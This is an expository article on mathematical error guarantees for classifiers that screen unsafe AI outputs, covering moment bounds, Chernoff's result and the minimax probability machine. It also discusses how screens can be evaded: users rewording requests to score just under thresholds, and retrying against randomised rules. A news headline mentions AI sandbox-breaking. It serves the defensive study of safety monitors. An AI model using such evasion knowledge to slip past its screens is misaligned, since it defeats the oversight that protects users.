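# Classifiers with guaranteed error rates for screening unsafe AI outputs

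## What a screen for unsafe outputs does and what an error guarantee says

A screen is a classifier that determines whether an AI system's output is sent to the user, blocked, or sent to a person for review. Companies that offer large language models to the public use screens to block outputs such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Every screen flags some harmless outputs and passes some harmful ones, and developers normally measure how often by running the screen on examples and counting the mistakes. An error guarantee is stronger than such a count because it is a mathematical statement that an error rate stays below a given limit whenever certain assumptions hold.

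One way to get such a limit is to use classifiers from robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics concerned with optimising for the worst case within a set of possibilities. These classifiers need only the mean and covariance of the safe outputs and of the unsafe ones, and they limit the error for every distribution that shares them. Another way is to count errors on labelled examples not used in training. Neither method is specific to language models, and both are hard to apply to their outputs because harmful ones are rare and what people ask for changes from month to month.

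### Scores and thresholds

A screen gives each output a numerical score and flags the output if the score reaches a threshold. The operator decides what happens to flagged outputs, and blocking is only one option. For example, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, when a request triggers the model's cybersecurity classifiers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

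The simplest screen runs after generation, reading the finished answer and giving it one score. But chat products show text while the model is still writing, so by the end it is too late to block anything. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, therefore trained a classifier that produces a new score after every token (a word or a piece of one). Each score estimates, from the text so far, whether the complete output will be harmful, and the system stops the stream as soon as a score passes the threshold. Because text that a user has already seen can't be taken back, the score for the whole output is the highest score at any of its tokens. A high score at a single token can therefore stop a harmless answer, and a long answer has more tokens at which this can happen.

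A screen can also work on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing each token. The usual tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate screening model with 4 billion parameters. A probe classifies by comparing a weighted sum with a cut-off, which is the form of classifier that the mean-and-covariance guarantees deal with.

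Smoothing is the standard way to keep a single high-scoring token from flagging harmless text. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested probes on users' prompts and replaced each token's score with a running average, half the new score and half the previous average, starting from zero. If three tokens score 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, the raw scores flag the text at the second token. The running averages are 0.05, 0.475 and about 0.29, so the text passes. A harmful passage that keeps scoring 0.9 would still cross the threshold by its second token.

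Many current systems chain two screens together. The first uses little compute and checks every output. It sends suspicious outputs to a more accurate screen, which uses more compute and decides whether to block them. The system blocks a harmless output only if both screens flag it, so it can tolerate many false alarms from the first. But a harmful output that the first screen misses never reaches the second, so the system misses at least as many harmful outputs as the first screen does.

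### Two error rates, one for each class

Write s(X) for the score of an output X, and t for the threshold. "Positive" means "unsafe" here, as in a medical test where a positive result is the bad news. The two error rates are then:

- false positive rate = P( s(X) ≥ t | X is safe ), the share of safe outputs that the screen flags;
- false negative rate = P( s(X) < t | X is unsafe ), the share of unsafe outputs that the screen passes.

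The vertical bar means "given that". The false positive rate is calculated from safe outputs only, and the false negative rate from unsafe outputs only. Each rate therefore depends on the class-conditional distribution, meaning the distribution of the data within one class, and not on the proportion of safe to unsafe outputs. If twice as many people asked for weapon recipes tomorrow, in the same ways as today, the screen would miss twice as many unsafe outputs, but its false negative rate would stay the same.

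Raising the threshold flags fewer safe outputs but lets more unsafe ones through. A screen can reach a false negative rate of zero by flagging everything, or a false positive rate of zero by flagging nothing, so a limit on one rate is of little use without the other. For their first prototype, Sharma and colleagues chose a design and thresholds that favoured catching harm, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which is too much for a commercial product however few unsafe outputs it missed.

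### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a screen has a false positive rate of 0.5% and a false negative rate of 5%, and 1 output in 10,000 is unsafe. A million outputs would then include 100 unsafe ones and 999,900 safe ones. The screen would catch 95 of the unsafe outputs and miss 5. It would also flag 0.5% of the safe ones, or about 5,000. Only about 1.9% of the roughly 5,095 flagged outputs would be unsafe, so a reviewer would have to read more than fifty of them, on average, to find each unsafe one.

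In general, with π for the share of outputs that are unsafe, α for the false positive rate and β for the false negative rate:

share of flagged outputs that are unsafe = π(1 − β) / [ π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α ]

The share of correct flags is low almost entirely because of the false positive rate α. A false negative rate of zero would raise the share from 1.9% to only 2.0%. To make half of the flags correct, α would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. The share also depends heavily on π, which the screen doesn't control. With the same two error rates on traffic in which 1 output in 100 is unsafe, about 66% of the flags are correct. A guarantee therefore has to concern the two class-wise error rates, because guaranteeing the share of correct flags would require guaranteeing how users behave.

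Overall accuracy is useless here for a related reason: in the example, a screen that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time.

In their study of activation probes, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume that harmful inputs make up a negligible fraction of real traffic, and they compare detectors only at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, giving more weight to the lower rates. Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, more than nine in ten flags would be wrong if 1 output in 10,000 were unsafe and the detector missed 5% of the unsafe ones.

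### What an error guarantee consists of

An operator might want a guarantee such as "With 95% confidence, this screen flags at most 1% of the safe outputs in our product's traffic, provided future traffic resembles the traffic we tested on." This guarantee has four parts, and dropping any of them changes its meaning.

The guarantee limits only the false positive rate. It doesn't limit how many unsafe outputs the screen misses or ensure that any given share of its flags are correct. It also doesn't specify what counts as one output. A limit per answer is much weaker than the same limit per conversation, because a conversation can contain many answers, and the screen could wrongly flag any of them. If each harmless answer has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a conversation of 50 harmless answers has nearly a 5% chance of at least one false alarm.

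The guarantee limits the average false positive rate across all the safe outputs of one product, so the rate can be much higher for some kinds of output. Suppose the limit is 1%, and 95% of the safe outputs are everyday chat while the other 5% are chemistry homework. If the screen flags 0.1% of the chat, it can flag 18% of the homework and still meet the limit. Sharma and colleagues saw something like this in practice, reporting that the rise in false positives from their classifiers was more noticeable on chemistry-related queries. The guarantee also doesn't promise anything about a single output. Once the threshold is fixed, the screen gives the same result for the same text every time, so a student whose answer is flagged can't get it through by retrying with the same text.

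The 95% confidence level limits how often an operator makes a false claim because the test sample happened to be unusually easy. If the operator repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh examples, the stated limit would be correct in at least 95% of the repetitions. The 95% is not the share of outputs that the screen gets right. Some guarantees have no confidence level. For example, a limit derived from a mean and a covariance is a theorem if both are known exactly. In practice people estimate them from a sample, so the limit again depends on which examples were drawn.

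The mean-and-covariance limit assumes that the mean and covariance are correct for the outputs the operator screens. Limits obtained by counting errors on held-out examples mainly assume that past and future examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Both assumptions fail when the data change, even if the screen is built on activations.

A measured error rate provides much less information than an error guarantee. It is the screen's error rate on one set of examples, and readers who want to apply it to next month's traffic have to supply the assumptions themselves.

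### Measured rates of current screens

The published figures for the screens below are all measured rates. The best known comes from Sharma and colleagues, who trained classifiers to block information about chemical weapons and compared refusals with and without them on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The paper gives 95% error bars based on the usual normal approximation. If the 19 is treated as a simple count, that approximation gives a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.55 percentage points. The range accounts only for sampling error and applies only to traffic from that period.

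The thresholds came from a search for the settings that caught the most harmful attempts while keeping false positives under fixed limits. The limits were an increase of 0.5 points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat (a public collection of real chatbot conversations), 5% on single-turn WildChat queries, and an increase of 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The screen met these limits on particular test sets, so they are not guaranteed error rates. The last two limits were ten times the first, which shows how much the acceptable rate depended on the material.

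*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports newer and lower figures. Its final system runs a linear probe first and a fine-tuned language model second, then decides using a weighted sum of their scores, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the language model. Cunningham and colleagues ran it in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 through December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the language model, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of all exchanges.

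The paper compares this 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which somewhat overstates the new design's improvement. When the same team rebuilt the older type of system, with an input classifier and an output classifier, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the fall from 0.38% happened before the probe was introduced. The team had set the rebuilt system's thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and did the same for a newer classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. On production traffic, the newer classifier refused 0.038%, so the two screens' rates differed by almost a factor of two despite being identical on WildChat. A screen's error rate therefore depends on the data it is measured on.

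The 0.05% figure is a flag rate, not a false positive rate, because some of the flagged exchanges were presumably harmful. The difference is small if unsafe outputs are as rare as in the example above, where 95 of the 500 flags per million would be correct and the false positive rate would be about 0.04%. A flag rate gives no information about how many unsafe outputs the screen misses, since a screen that flagged one exchange in 2,000 at random would also have a flag rate of 0.05%.

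Miss rates are harder to measure because nobody has a labeled random sample of truly harmful traffic. Developers instead use attempts to elicit harmful outputs that they or hired testers constructed. On one such set, the system of Sharma and colleagues blocked 95% of the attempts, against 14% for the same model without classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues mostly report how many serious vulnerabilities testers found per thousand queries, which fell from 0.019 for the rebuilt older system to 0.005 for the final one. These figures help compare systems under attack, but neither can be converted into a false negative rate, and the second is based on a single vulnerability in about 198,000 queries.

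The public numbers for the 2026 models are vaguer. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that Fable 5's safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests and trigger on average in less than 5% of sessions. This figure is not comparable to the 0.05% because a session can contain many exchanges and the triggers include correct ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 22 September for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a temporarily wider safety margin while the company works to reduce false positives.

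The most recent figure is from November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. These are relative changes with no starting rate. Fewer blocks could also mean more misses. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but gives no rate for this claim about false negatives.

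OpenAI also screens in two tiers, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns a high-harm subject such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute runs only if it does. They cite no error rates for this system.

Even a careful outside measurement can soon be out of date. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which tests how often Fable 5's classifier refuses harmless exam questions, begins by warning that the measured rates are a snapshot, because the classifier runs on the company's servers and can change without any change to the model.

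### How much error rates vary between screens and subjects

Anthropic's figures cover one company's screens on a few subjects. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 screens from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others in *POLY-GUARD*, using more than 100,000 examples in eight fields, including finance, law, education and cybersecurity. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 real policy documents and had language models write examples that break a given rule, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic. They report recall, the share of unsafe examples that a screen flags. The table shows the false negative rate, which is 100% minus recall, for five of the screens.

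| False negative rate (%) | Finance | Law | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 14.0 | 25.7 | 15.6 | 45.4 | 10.0 |
| WildGuard (AllenAI) | 22.9 | 36.2 | 34.8 | 49.7 | 13.8 |
| LlamaGuard 4 (Meta) | 39.4 | 34.2 | 76.9 | 71.0 | 24.1 |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 47.0 | 66.9 | 56.1 | 62.6 | 20.3 |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 100.0 | 99.7 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 98.2 |

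Miss rates vary widely between subjects for the same screen, and between screens for the same subject. IBM's screen misses one in ten cybersecurity examples and nearly half of the coding ones. On finance, the five screens' miss rates range from 14% to 100%. A bank or a school would therefore learn almost nothing from a product's false negative rate averaged over all subjects.

Some of the spread probably reflects differences in what each vendor set out to block. The benchmark counts an output as unsafe if it breaks one of the collected rules, so a screen built to a different list will be charged with missing outputs it was never meant to catch. Any guarantee therefore assumes a definition of "unsafe", because a limit on the false negative rate holds only for the chosen labels.

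Kang and colleagues find that the screens often err toward letting harmful material through rather than flagging harmless material. Their safe examples are deliberately hard, because each one is on the same topic as an unsafe one. The false positive rate on such examples can be far higher than on ordinary traffic, where most conversations are far from any forbidden subject.

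## The largest error possible when only a mean and a variance are known

Suppose an operator knows only the mean μ and standard deviation σ (the square root of the variance) of the scores of safe outputs, and sets the threshold t above the mean. Many distributions have that mean and standard deviation, and their false positive rates can differ. These distributions form an ambiguity set, the set of distributions for which a guarantee must hold. The moment bound is the largest false positive rate that any of them can produce. A guarantee based on this bound is distributionally robust because it holds for every distribution in the set, not just one that the operator has assumed.

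Standard deviations are the easiest unit to work in. For a safe output X, let Z = (s(X) − μ)/σ, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and let d = (t − μ)/σ. The screen flags the output when Z ≥ d. If safe scores have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a threshold of 0.25 gives d = 3. For misses, the threshold is some number of standard deviations below the mean of the unsafe class, so by symmetry the same inequality applies to both error rates.

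### Deriving the bound

The derivation needs only Markov's inequality: if a quantity is never negative, the chance that it reaches a level c is at most its mean divided by c. (If a fifth of the values were 10 or more, the mean would have to be at least 2.)

Z can be negative, so Markov's inequality doesn't apply to it directly. Squaring fixes this, and adding a constant first gives a better result. Take any number u ≥ 0. Whenever Z ≥ d, it is also true that (Z + u)² ≥ (d + u)². The mean of (Z + u)² is 1 + u², because Z has mean 0 and variance 1. Markov's inequality then gives

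P(Z ≥ d) ≤ (1 + u²) / (d + u)².

This holds for every u, so the best choice is the u that makes the right-hand side smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives u(d + u) = 1 + u², which simplifies to u = 1/d. With this value the numerator is (d² + 1)/d² and the denominator is (d² + 1)²/d², so

P(Z ≥ d) ≤ 1 / (1 + d²).

For d = 3, the bound is 11.1% with u = 0, 12.5% with u = 1, and 10% with u = 1/3. Setting u = 0 gives Chebyshev's older inequality, 1/d², which limits the chance of landing far from the mean in either direction. The improved version for one direction is Cantelli's inequality, which Francesco Cantelli published in 1928. *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) proves it in a single line by starting with the best u.

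The false positive rate is the average of a step function that is 0 for scores the screen passes and 1 for scores it flags. The parabola ((z + u)/(d + u))² is never below this step, so its average is at least the false positive rate. That average depends only on the mean and variance of the scores, so these two moments are enough to bound the rate.

### The distribution that reaches the bound

No smaller bound is possible from the mean and variance alone, because one distribution reaches this bound exactly. Let Z equal d with probability 1/(1 + d²), and −1/d otherwise. For d = 3, Z is 3 with probability 10% and −1/3 with probability 90%. The mean is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, the variance is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and the chance of reaching 3 is exactly 10%. Ion and colleagues show that no other distribution reaches the bound. The miss rate can approach the bound but not reach it, because a screen misses only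 outputs that score strictly below the threshold, so the worst distribution must place its extreme value just under the threshold.

In the example above, the worst case is a product in which 10% of safe outputs score exactly 0.25 and the rest score about 0.083, which no real traffic resembles. *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020) reports the standard criticism that only pathological distributions reach the bound in Chebyshev's inequality.

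The criticism is fair as to the exact shape, but a milder version of the shape is quite plausible for a screen. If the chemistry homework in the earlier example scores far above the everyday chat, the scores form a large group near the mean and a small one high up, much like the two-point distribution. An operator who assumed a normal distribution would badly underestimate the false positive rate. On the unsafe side, people who keep rewording a request until it gets through will tend to produce outputs that score just below the threshold. (Their attempts will probably change the mean and variance of the unsafe class too, and then the bound is no longer about the right distribution.)

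### From one score to many measurements

Write θᵀx for a linear probe's weighted sum, where x is the list of activations and θ the list of weights. The outputs the probe flags form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. If a class has mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, the weighted sum has mean θᵀμ and variance θᵀΣθ, so Cantelli's inequality applies with

d = (t − θᵀμ) / √(θᵀΣθ).

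Knowing the full covariance matrix, which for 5,000 activations has more than 12 million distinct entries, gives no smaller bound than knowing the variance of the sum alone. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) give a proof in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that they credit to Popescu. The proof starts with any distribution of the sum that has the right mean and variance, including the two-point one. It then adds variation in directions that leave the sum unchanged, until the activations have the required mean vector and covariance matrix. Every bad case for a single score is therefore also possible for the activations. The covariance matrix is still useful for choosing θ, but once θ is fixed, the bound uses only the variance of the sum from it. The number of activations doesn't appear in the bound either.

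Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin proved a more general result for any closed convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). The chance of landing in the region is at most 1/(1 + Δ²), where Δ is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean to the region's nearest point. This distance is measured in standard deviations and allows for the data being more spread out in some directions than in others. The worst distribution puts a share 1/(1 + Δ²) of the outputs exactly on the nearest point and balances them with the rest on the far side of the mean. For a half-space, Δ equals d. The result can fail for regions that aren't convex. For example, the region "at least d standard deviations from the mean, in either direction" has Chebyshev's larger bound of 1/d² when d ≥ 1.

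In 1964, Isii proved the duality theorem behind such results. The theorem shows that, under mild conditions, searching for the worst distribution and searching for the lowest parabola above the step give the same answer, which is why the two calculations above both gave 1/(1 + d²). Bertsimas and Popescu later derived probability inequalities from partial information about a distribution. Kuhn and colleagues list Bertsimas and Popescu's 2002 and 2005 papers among the works often credited with starting modern distributionally robust optimisation.

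All of this assumes that the values can be any size. *Chebyshev Inequalities for Products of Random Variables* (2016) states this condition with its bound for convex regions. Many screens produce scores between 0 and 1, and there the bound can be larger than necessary. Suppose safe scores have mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.05, and the threshold is 0.1. Then d = 1.8 and Cantelli's inequality gives 23.6%, but the error rate could reach that bound only if most outputs scored −0.018, which is impossible. Markov's inequality applied directly to the score gives 0.01/0.1 = 10%. The bound also depends on the scale. A probe's weighted sum and the 0-to-1 score computed from it lead to the same decisions but usually have different values of d, and so different bounds. Both of these bounds are valid if the moments are exact, and the operator may use the smaller.

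### How far away the threshold has to be

An operator usually starts from the error limit e and wants to know where the threshold can go. Setting 1/(1 + d²) equal to e and solving for d gives the required distance:

κ(e) = √( (1 − e) / e ).

Kuhn and colleagues trace this formula to work published between 2001 and 2003 by Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and others. That work includes the minimax probability machine, a linear classifier that minimizes the larger of its two worst-case error rates. At most 1% of scores can lie more than κ(1%) standard deviations above the mean. A slightly stronger guarantee also holds, because the average of the top 1% of scores can't lie further out than that either.

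The table compares the required distance with the distances that suffice under extra assumptions. "Single-peaked" means the density rises to one peak and then falls. "Sub-Gaussian" here means the tails satisfy an exponential bound that also holds for a normal distribution with the same variance.

| Error limit | Any distribution | Symmetric | Single-peaked | Symmetric and single-peaked | Sub-Gaussian | Normal |
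|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.00 | 2.24 | 1.86 | 1.49 | 2.15 | 1.28 |
| 5% | 4.36 | 3.16 | 2.81 | 2.11 | 2.45 | 1.64 |
| 1% | 9.95 | 7.07 | 6.59 | 4.71 | 3.03 | 2.33 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 22.4 | 21.1 | 14.9 | 3.72 | 3.09 |

If an operator put the threshold 9.95 standard deviations above the safe mean to guarantee a false positive rate of at most 1%, and the scores turned out to be normally distributed, the actual rate would be around 10⁻²³. The screen would miss many more unsafe outputs than necessary. The required distance grows by a factor of about 3.2 for each tenfold reduction in the guaranteed rate. Anthropic's newest published system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, and guaranteeing a false positive rate that low from the mean and variance alone requires a threshold 44.7 standard deviations above the safe mean.

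### What each extra assumption buys

Symmetry reduces the bound to 1/(2d²) for d ≥ 1, because Chebyshev's inequality allows a probability of at most 1/d² in the two tails together, and symmetry splits it equally between them. Symmetry is an odd assumption for a screen, because safe scores tend to bunch near the bottom of the scale with a tail towards the threshold.

A single peak is more believable. Mercadier and Strobel (2021), in *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications*, derive the bound for this case in the same way as Cantelli's. They start from a known inequality for single-peaked distributions that limits deviations from any chosen point, shift the point by u, and again find that u = 1/d is best. The result is

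P(Z ≥ d) ≤ (4/9) · 1/(1 + d²), for d² ≥ 5/3,

and the required distance becomes √(4/(9e) − 1) for limits up to 1/6. At 1% this is 6.59 standard deviations, about a third less than without the assumption.

Mercadier and Strobel also compared this distance with daily share returns of 1,748 firms from 1978 to 2020. In more than 10 million rolling 60-day windows and more than 10 million 260-day windows, the worst 1% of returns never began further out than the formula allows. The 60-day comparison could hardly have failed, since none of 60 numbers can lie more than about 7.7 standard deviations from their own mean. The 260-day comparison is better evidence of how cautious the formula is for share prices, but it isn't evidence about screens. They also tested the assumption of a single peak on quarterly stretches of returns, adjusted for changing volatility, and couldn't reject it in 96% of cases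 (against 54% for normality). But a quarter has only about 60 trading days, so the test could easily miss a small second peak. Such a peak is the main worry for a screen, because a subject like chemistry homework would create one.

Assuming a single peak doesn't help enough at low error limits, even where the assumption is true. It reduces the required distance by roughly a third at limits of 5% and below, but the distance still grows by a factor of about 3.2 for each tenfold reduction in the limit, and a limit of 0.1% requires 21 standard deviations.

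To slow that growth, an assumption has to restrict the tails. The sub-Gaussian one requires that the mean of exp(λZ) is at most exp(λ²/2) for every number λ. A normal distribution meets this with equality. Applying Markov's inequality to exp(λZ) in place of the square gives P(Z ≥ d) ≤ exp(λ²/2 − λd), which is smallest at λ = d, so

P(Z ≥ d) ≤ exp(−d²/2).

The required distance is now √(2 ln(1/e)). Lowering the error limit from 1% to 0.1% adds only 0.7 standard deviations, compared with more than 21 under the plain moment bound. At 10%, the sub-Gaussian distance is longer than the single-peaked one, so the sub-Gaussian assumption helps only at low limits. If the tails are somewhat heavier and the condition holds only with exp(c²λ²/2) for some c above 1, every distance is multiplied by c.

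At the error rates screens aim for, the guarantee depends almost entirely on this assumption, which is also the hardest to check. It concerns the rarest scores, and an operator needs many thousands of safe outputs to see how scores behave at the 1-in-1,000 level. With that many, the operator could simply count how often the screen flags them.

### Chernoff's two-class result

The bounds so far treat one class at a time. In the late 1960s, statisticians working on pattern recognition asked how large the classification error can be when an object is equally likely to come from either of two populations and only the mean and variance of a measurement are known for each. Becker conjectured the answer in a 1968 book. Herman Chernoff proved it in *A Bound on the Classification Error for Discriminating Between Populations*, a Stanford technical report of January 1970, published the following year.

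Nishi (1979), in *On the Method of H. Chernoff in Classificatory Problem Between Two Categories*, restates the result. Let S be the gap between the means divided by the sum of the standard deviations:

S = |μ₁ − μ₂| / (σ₁ + σ₂).

For any pair of distributions with these moments, the best rule for that pair has an error of at most 1/(2(1 + S²)), and some pair reaches this value.

Chernoff gave an analytical proof and a geometrical one. The geometrical proof uses the fact that, when both classes are equally common, the best rule's error is half of the overlap between the two distributions, so the worst pair is the one that overlaps most. It is enough to consider overlap at a single point. The largest share of a class that can lie at a point d standard deviations from its mean is 1/(1 + d²), the same expression as in Cantelli's inequality. Moving the shared point towards one mean raises this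 limit for that class and lowers it for the other. The overlap is therefore largest when the point is the same number of standard deviations from both means, and that number is S.

Nishi used the same method to study the effect of also knowing the fourth moment, which is the average fourth power of the measurement and is sensitive to extreme values. In the symmetric case, the two means lie equally far on either side of zero, and the classes have the same second and fourth moments. Knowing the fourth moment then lowers Chernoff's bound only if that moment is smaller than the fourth moment of the two-point distributions in the worst pair.

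### Who chooses first

Chernoff's bound is half of Cantelli's 1/(1 + S²), but it applies when the rule is designed for distributions that are already known. An operator who must choose the rule knowing only the moments cannot use it as a guarantee, because the guarantee must hold for every distribution with those moments.

Suppose, for example, that safe and unsafe scores have the same standard deviation and their means are 6 standard deviations apart, so S = 3. The best threshold is the midpoint, 3 standard deviations from each mean. The worst safe distribution puts 10% of its outputs on the midpoint, where the screen flags them, and the worst unsafe distribution puts 10% just below it, where the screen passes them. Both error rates, and therefore their average, are then 10% or negligibly less.

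If the distributions are instead chosen before the rule, the worst pair has 10% of each class exactly at the midpoint and the other 90% 3.33 standard deviations away, with the two classes on opposite sides. A rule designed for this pair classifies the separated points correctly but has to assign the midpoint to one class, so one error rate is 10% and the other is zero. The average is 5%, which matches Chernoff's formula. Therefore, no method that uses only the means and variances can guarantee an average error rate below 5%.

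In *Mathematical Programming Approach to a Minimax Theorem of Statistical Discrimination*, Isii and Taga extended Chernoff's problem to several measurements with known covariance matrices and to classes that aren't equally common. They showed that if the rule may decide at random for some outputs, the lowest worst-case error a single rule can achieve equals the highest error that remains when the best rule is chosen for each distribution. If the rule has to be a linear cut-off, its worst-case error is generally larger. They published the theory at greater length in *Bound on the Classification Error for Discriminating Between Multivariate Populations* (1978).

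In the example, a random rule can guarantee an error rate of 5% where the threshold guarantees 10%. One such rule always passes outputs more than 1.38 standard deviations below the midpoint and always flags those more than 1.38 above it. In between, the chance of a flag rises from about 16% at one standard deviation below the midpoint to 50% at the midpoint. The threshold does worst when some safe outputs fall exactly on it and some unsafe ones fall just below. The random rule avoids this problem because its chance of a flag barely changes between those two scores. However, someone whose harmful answer was blocked could ask for it again until chance let it through, so operators have good reason to keep fixed thresholds and accept the larger bound.

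Let π be the share of the rarer class and D the Mahalanobis distance between the two means, measured with the covariance of the common class. Isii and Taga's treatment of unequal classes implies that if (1 − π)/π is at least 1 + D², the rule with the smallest worst-case overall error assigns everything to the common class. With 1 unsafe output in 10,000, this applies unless the means are at least about 100 standard deviations apart. A screen chosen to minimise the worst-case overall error would therefore never flag anything, which is one more reason to limit the two error rates separately.

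## Building a classifier that meets two chosen error limits

To limit the two error rates separately, an operator can write each limit as a condition on the classifier, then have a computer search for weights and a threshold that meet both conditions. Let μ₀ and Σ₀ be the mean and covariance matrix of the safe class, and μ₁ and Σ₁ those of the unsafe class. Let e₀ be the limit on the false positive rate and e₁ the limit on the false negative rate. As before, the linear classifier computes the weighted sum θᵀx and flags the output when the sum reaches the threshold t.

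### Chance constraints

A chance constraint requires an event to have at least a stated probability. Here the events are correct classifications, so there are two constraints:

- P( θᵀX < t | X is safe ) ≥ 1 − e₀
- P( θᵀX ≥ t | X is unsafe ) ≥ 1 − e₁

Li, Bao and Xing (2025) point out in *Globalized distributionally robust chance-constrained support vector machine based on core sets* that such constraints are difficult to use directly. The true distributions are usually unknown, and even when they are known, the resulting optimisation problem is often hard to solve.

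A distributionally robust chance constraint replaces the unknown distribution with an ambiguity set and requires the probability to be high enough for every distribution in that set. For the safe class, the smallest value of P(θᵀX < t) over all distributions with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀ must be at least 1 − e₀. This constraint is much easier to check than the original one, even though the set contains infinitely many distributions, because Cantelli's inequality gives the worst case as a simple formula.

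Some other ambiguity sets are harder to work with. A popular one contains all distributions within a certain Wasserstein distance of the training data. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Li and colleagues cite a classifier that uses this kind of set and leads to a mixed-integer program, where some variables can only be 0 or 1. Such programs can become very slow to solve as they grow.

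### From a probability to a distance

The worst-case false positive rate is at most e₀ exactly when the threshold lies at least the required distance, κ(e₀) = √((1 − e₀)/e₀) standard deviations, above the safe mean. The same argument works for misses, so the two robust constraints become

- t − θᵀμ₀ ≥ κ(e₀) √(θᵀΣ₀θ)
- θᵀμ₁ − t ≥ κ(e₁) √(θᵀΣ₁θ)

Dividing both sides of each condition by the length of θ turns the left side into the ordinary distance from the class mean to the boundary, and the right side into κ times the standard deviation of the class in the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

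Mathematicians call these second-order cone conditions. A second-order cone is the set of all pairs of a number r and a vector v in which r is at least the length of v. When v has two entries, the set is shaped like an ice-cream cone. The square root √(θᵀΣθ) is the length of the vector Σ^(1/2)θ, so each condition requires a number and a vector of this form to lie in the cone. The conditions are convex, meaning that if two classifiers meet them, so does any weighted average of the two. In practice, this means a solver that minimises a convex quantity under these conditions can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

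Suppose, for example, that the weighted sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for safe outputs, and mean 12 and standard deviation 2 for unsafe ones. The operator accepts 5% false positives and 10% false negatives. Since κ(5%) is 4.36, the threshold must be at least 0 + 4.36 × 1 = 4.36. Since κ(10%) is 3, it must be at most 12 − 3 × 2 = 6. Any threshold from 4.36 to 6 therefore meets both limits, whatever the shapes of the two distributions.

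### The minimax probability machine

The oldest of the three main designs doesn't ask the operator for limits. Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, in *Minimax Probability Machine* (2001), use the same limit for both classes and look for the smallest one that a linear classifier can guarantee. Adding the two cone conditions, with the same κ in both, removes the threshold:

θᵀ(μ₁ − μ₀) ≥ κ ( √(θᵀΣ₀θ) + √(θᵀΣ₁θ) ).

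The largest possible κ for given weights is therefore the gap between the means divided by the sum of the standard deviations, which is the S in Chernoff's bound. The minimax probability machine uses the weights that maximise S. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change S, so the program can fix θᵀ(μ₁ − μ₀) at 1 and minimise the sum of the two standard deviations, which is a convex problem. The best κ is 1 divided by that minimum. The threshold goes κ standard deviations above the safe mean, and both error rates are at most 1/(1 + κ²).

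In the example above, κ is 12/(1 + 2) = 4, so the threshold is 4 and both error rates are at most 1/17, or 5.9%. This classifier exceeds the operator's 5% limit on false positives, even though other thresholds meet both limits.

With several measurements, the bound also depends on how they are weighted. Suppose two uncorrelated measurements each have class means 6 apart, and both classes have a standard deviation of 1 on the first measurement and 3 on the second. Using the first alone gives S = 3 and a bound of 10%. Weighting both equally raises the bound to 21.7%, because adding the noisier measurement doubles the separation but more than triples the spread. The minimax weights are in the ratio 9 to 1 and give a bound of 9.1%.

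Lanckriet and colleagues also worked out the case where both classes are normally distributed. The required distance is then shorter than κ, but the best boundary stays the same because it still has to maximize the same S. The stated error rate in the example falls from 5.9% to about 0.003%.

### Letting the two limits differ

Equal worst-case error rates are rarely desirable. *The Minimum Error Minimax Probability Machine* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of diagnosing an epidemic disease, where missing an infected patient is much worse than a false alarm. The paper proposes two alternatives to equal rates.

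Their biased version fixes the limit for the less important class and makes the worst-case error for the other class as small as possible. If the operator in the example fixes false positives at 5%, the threshold is 4.36 and the best guarantee for misses is 6.4%. With several measurements, the program maximises

( 1 − κ(e₀) √(θᵀΣ₀θ) ) / √(θᵀΣ₁θ), with θᵀ(μ₁ − μ₀) = 1,

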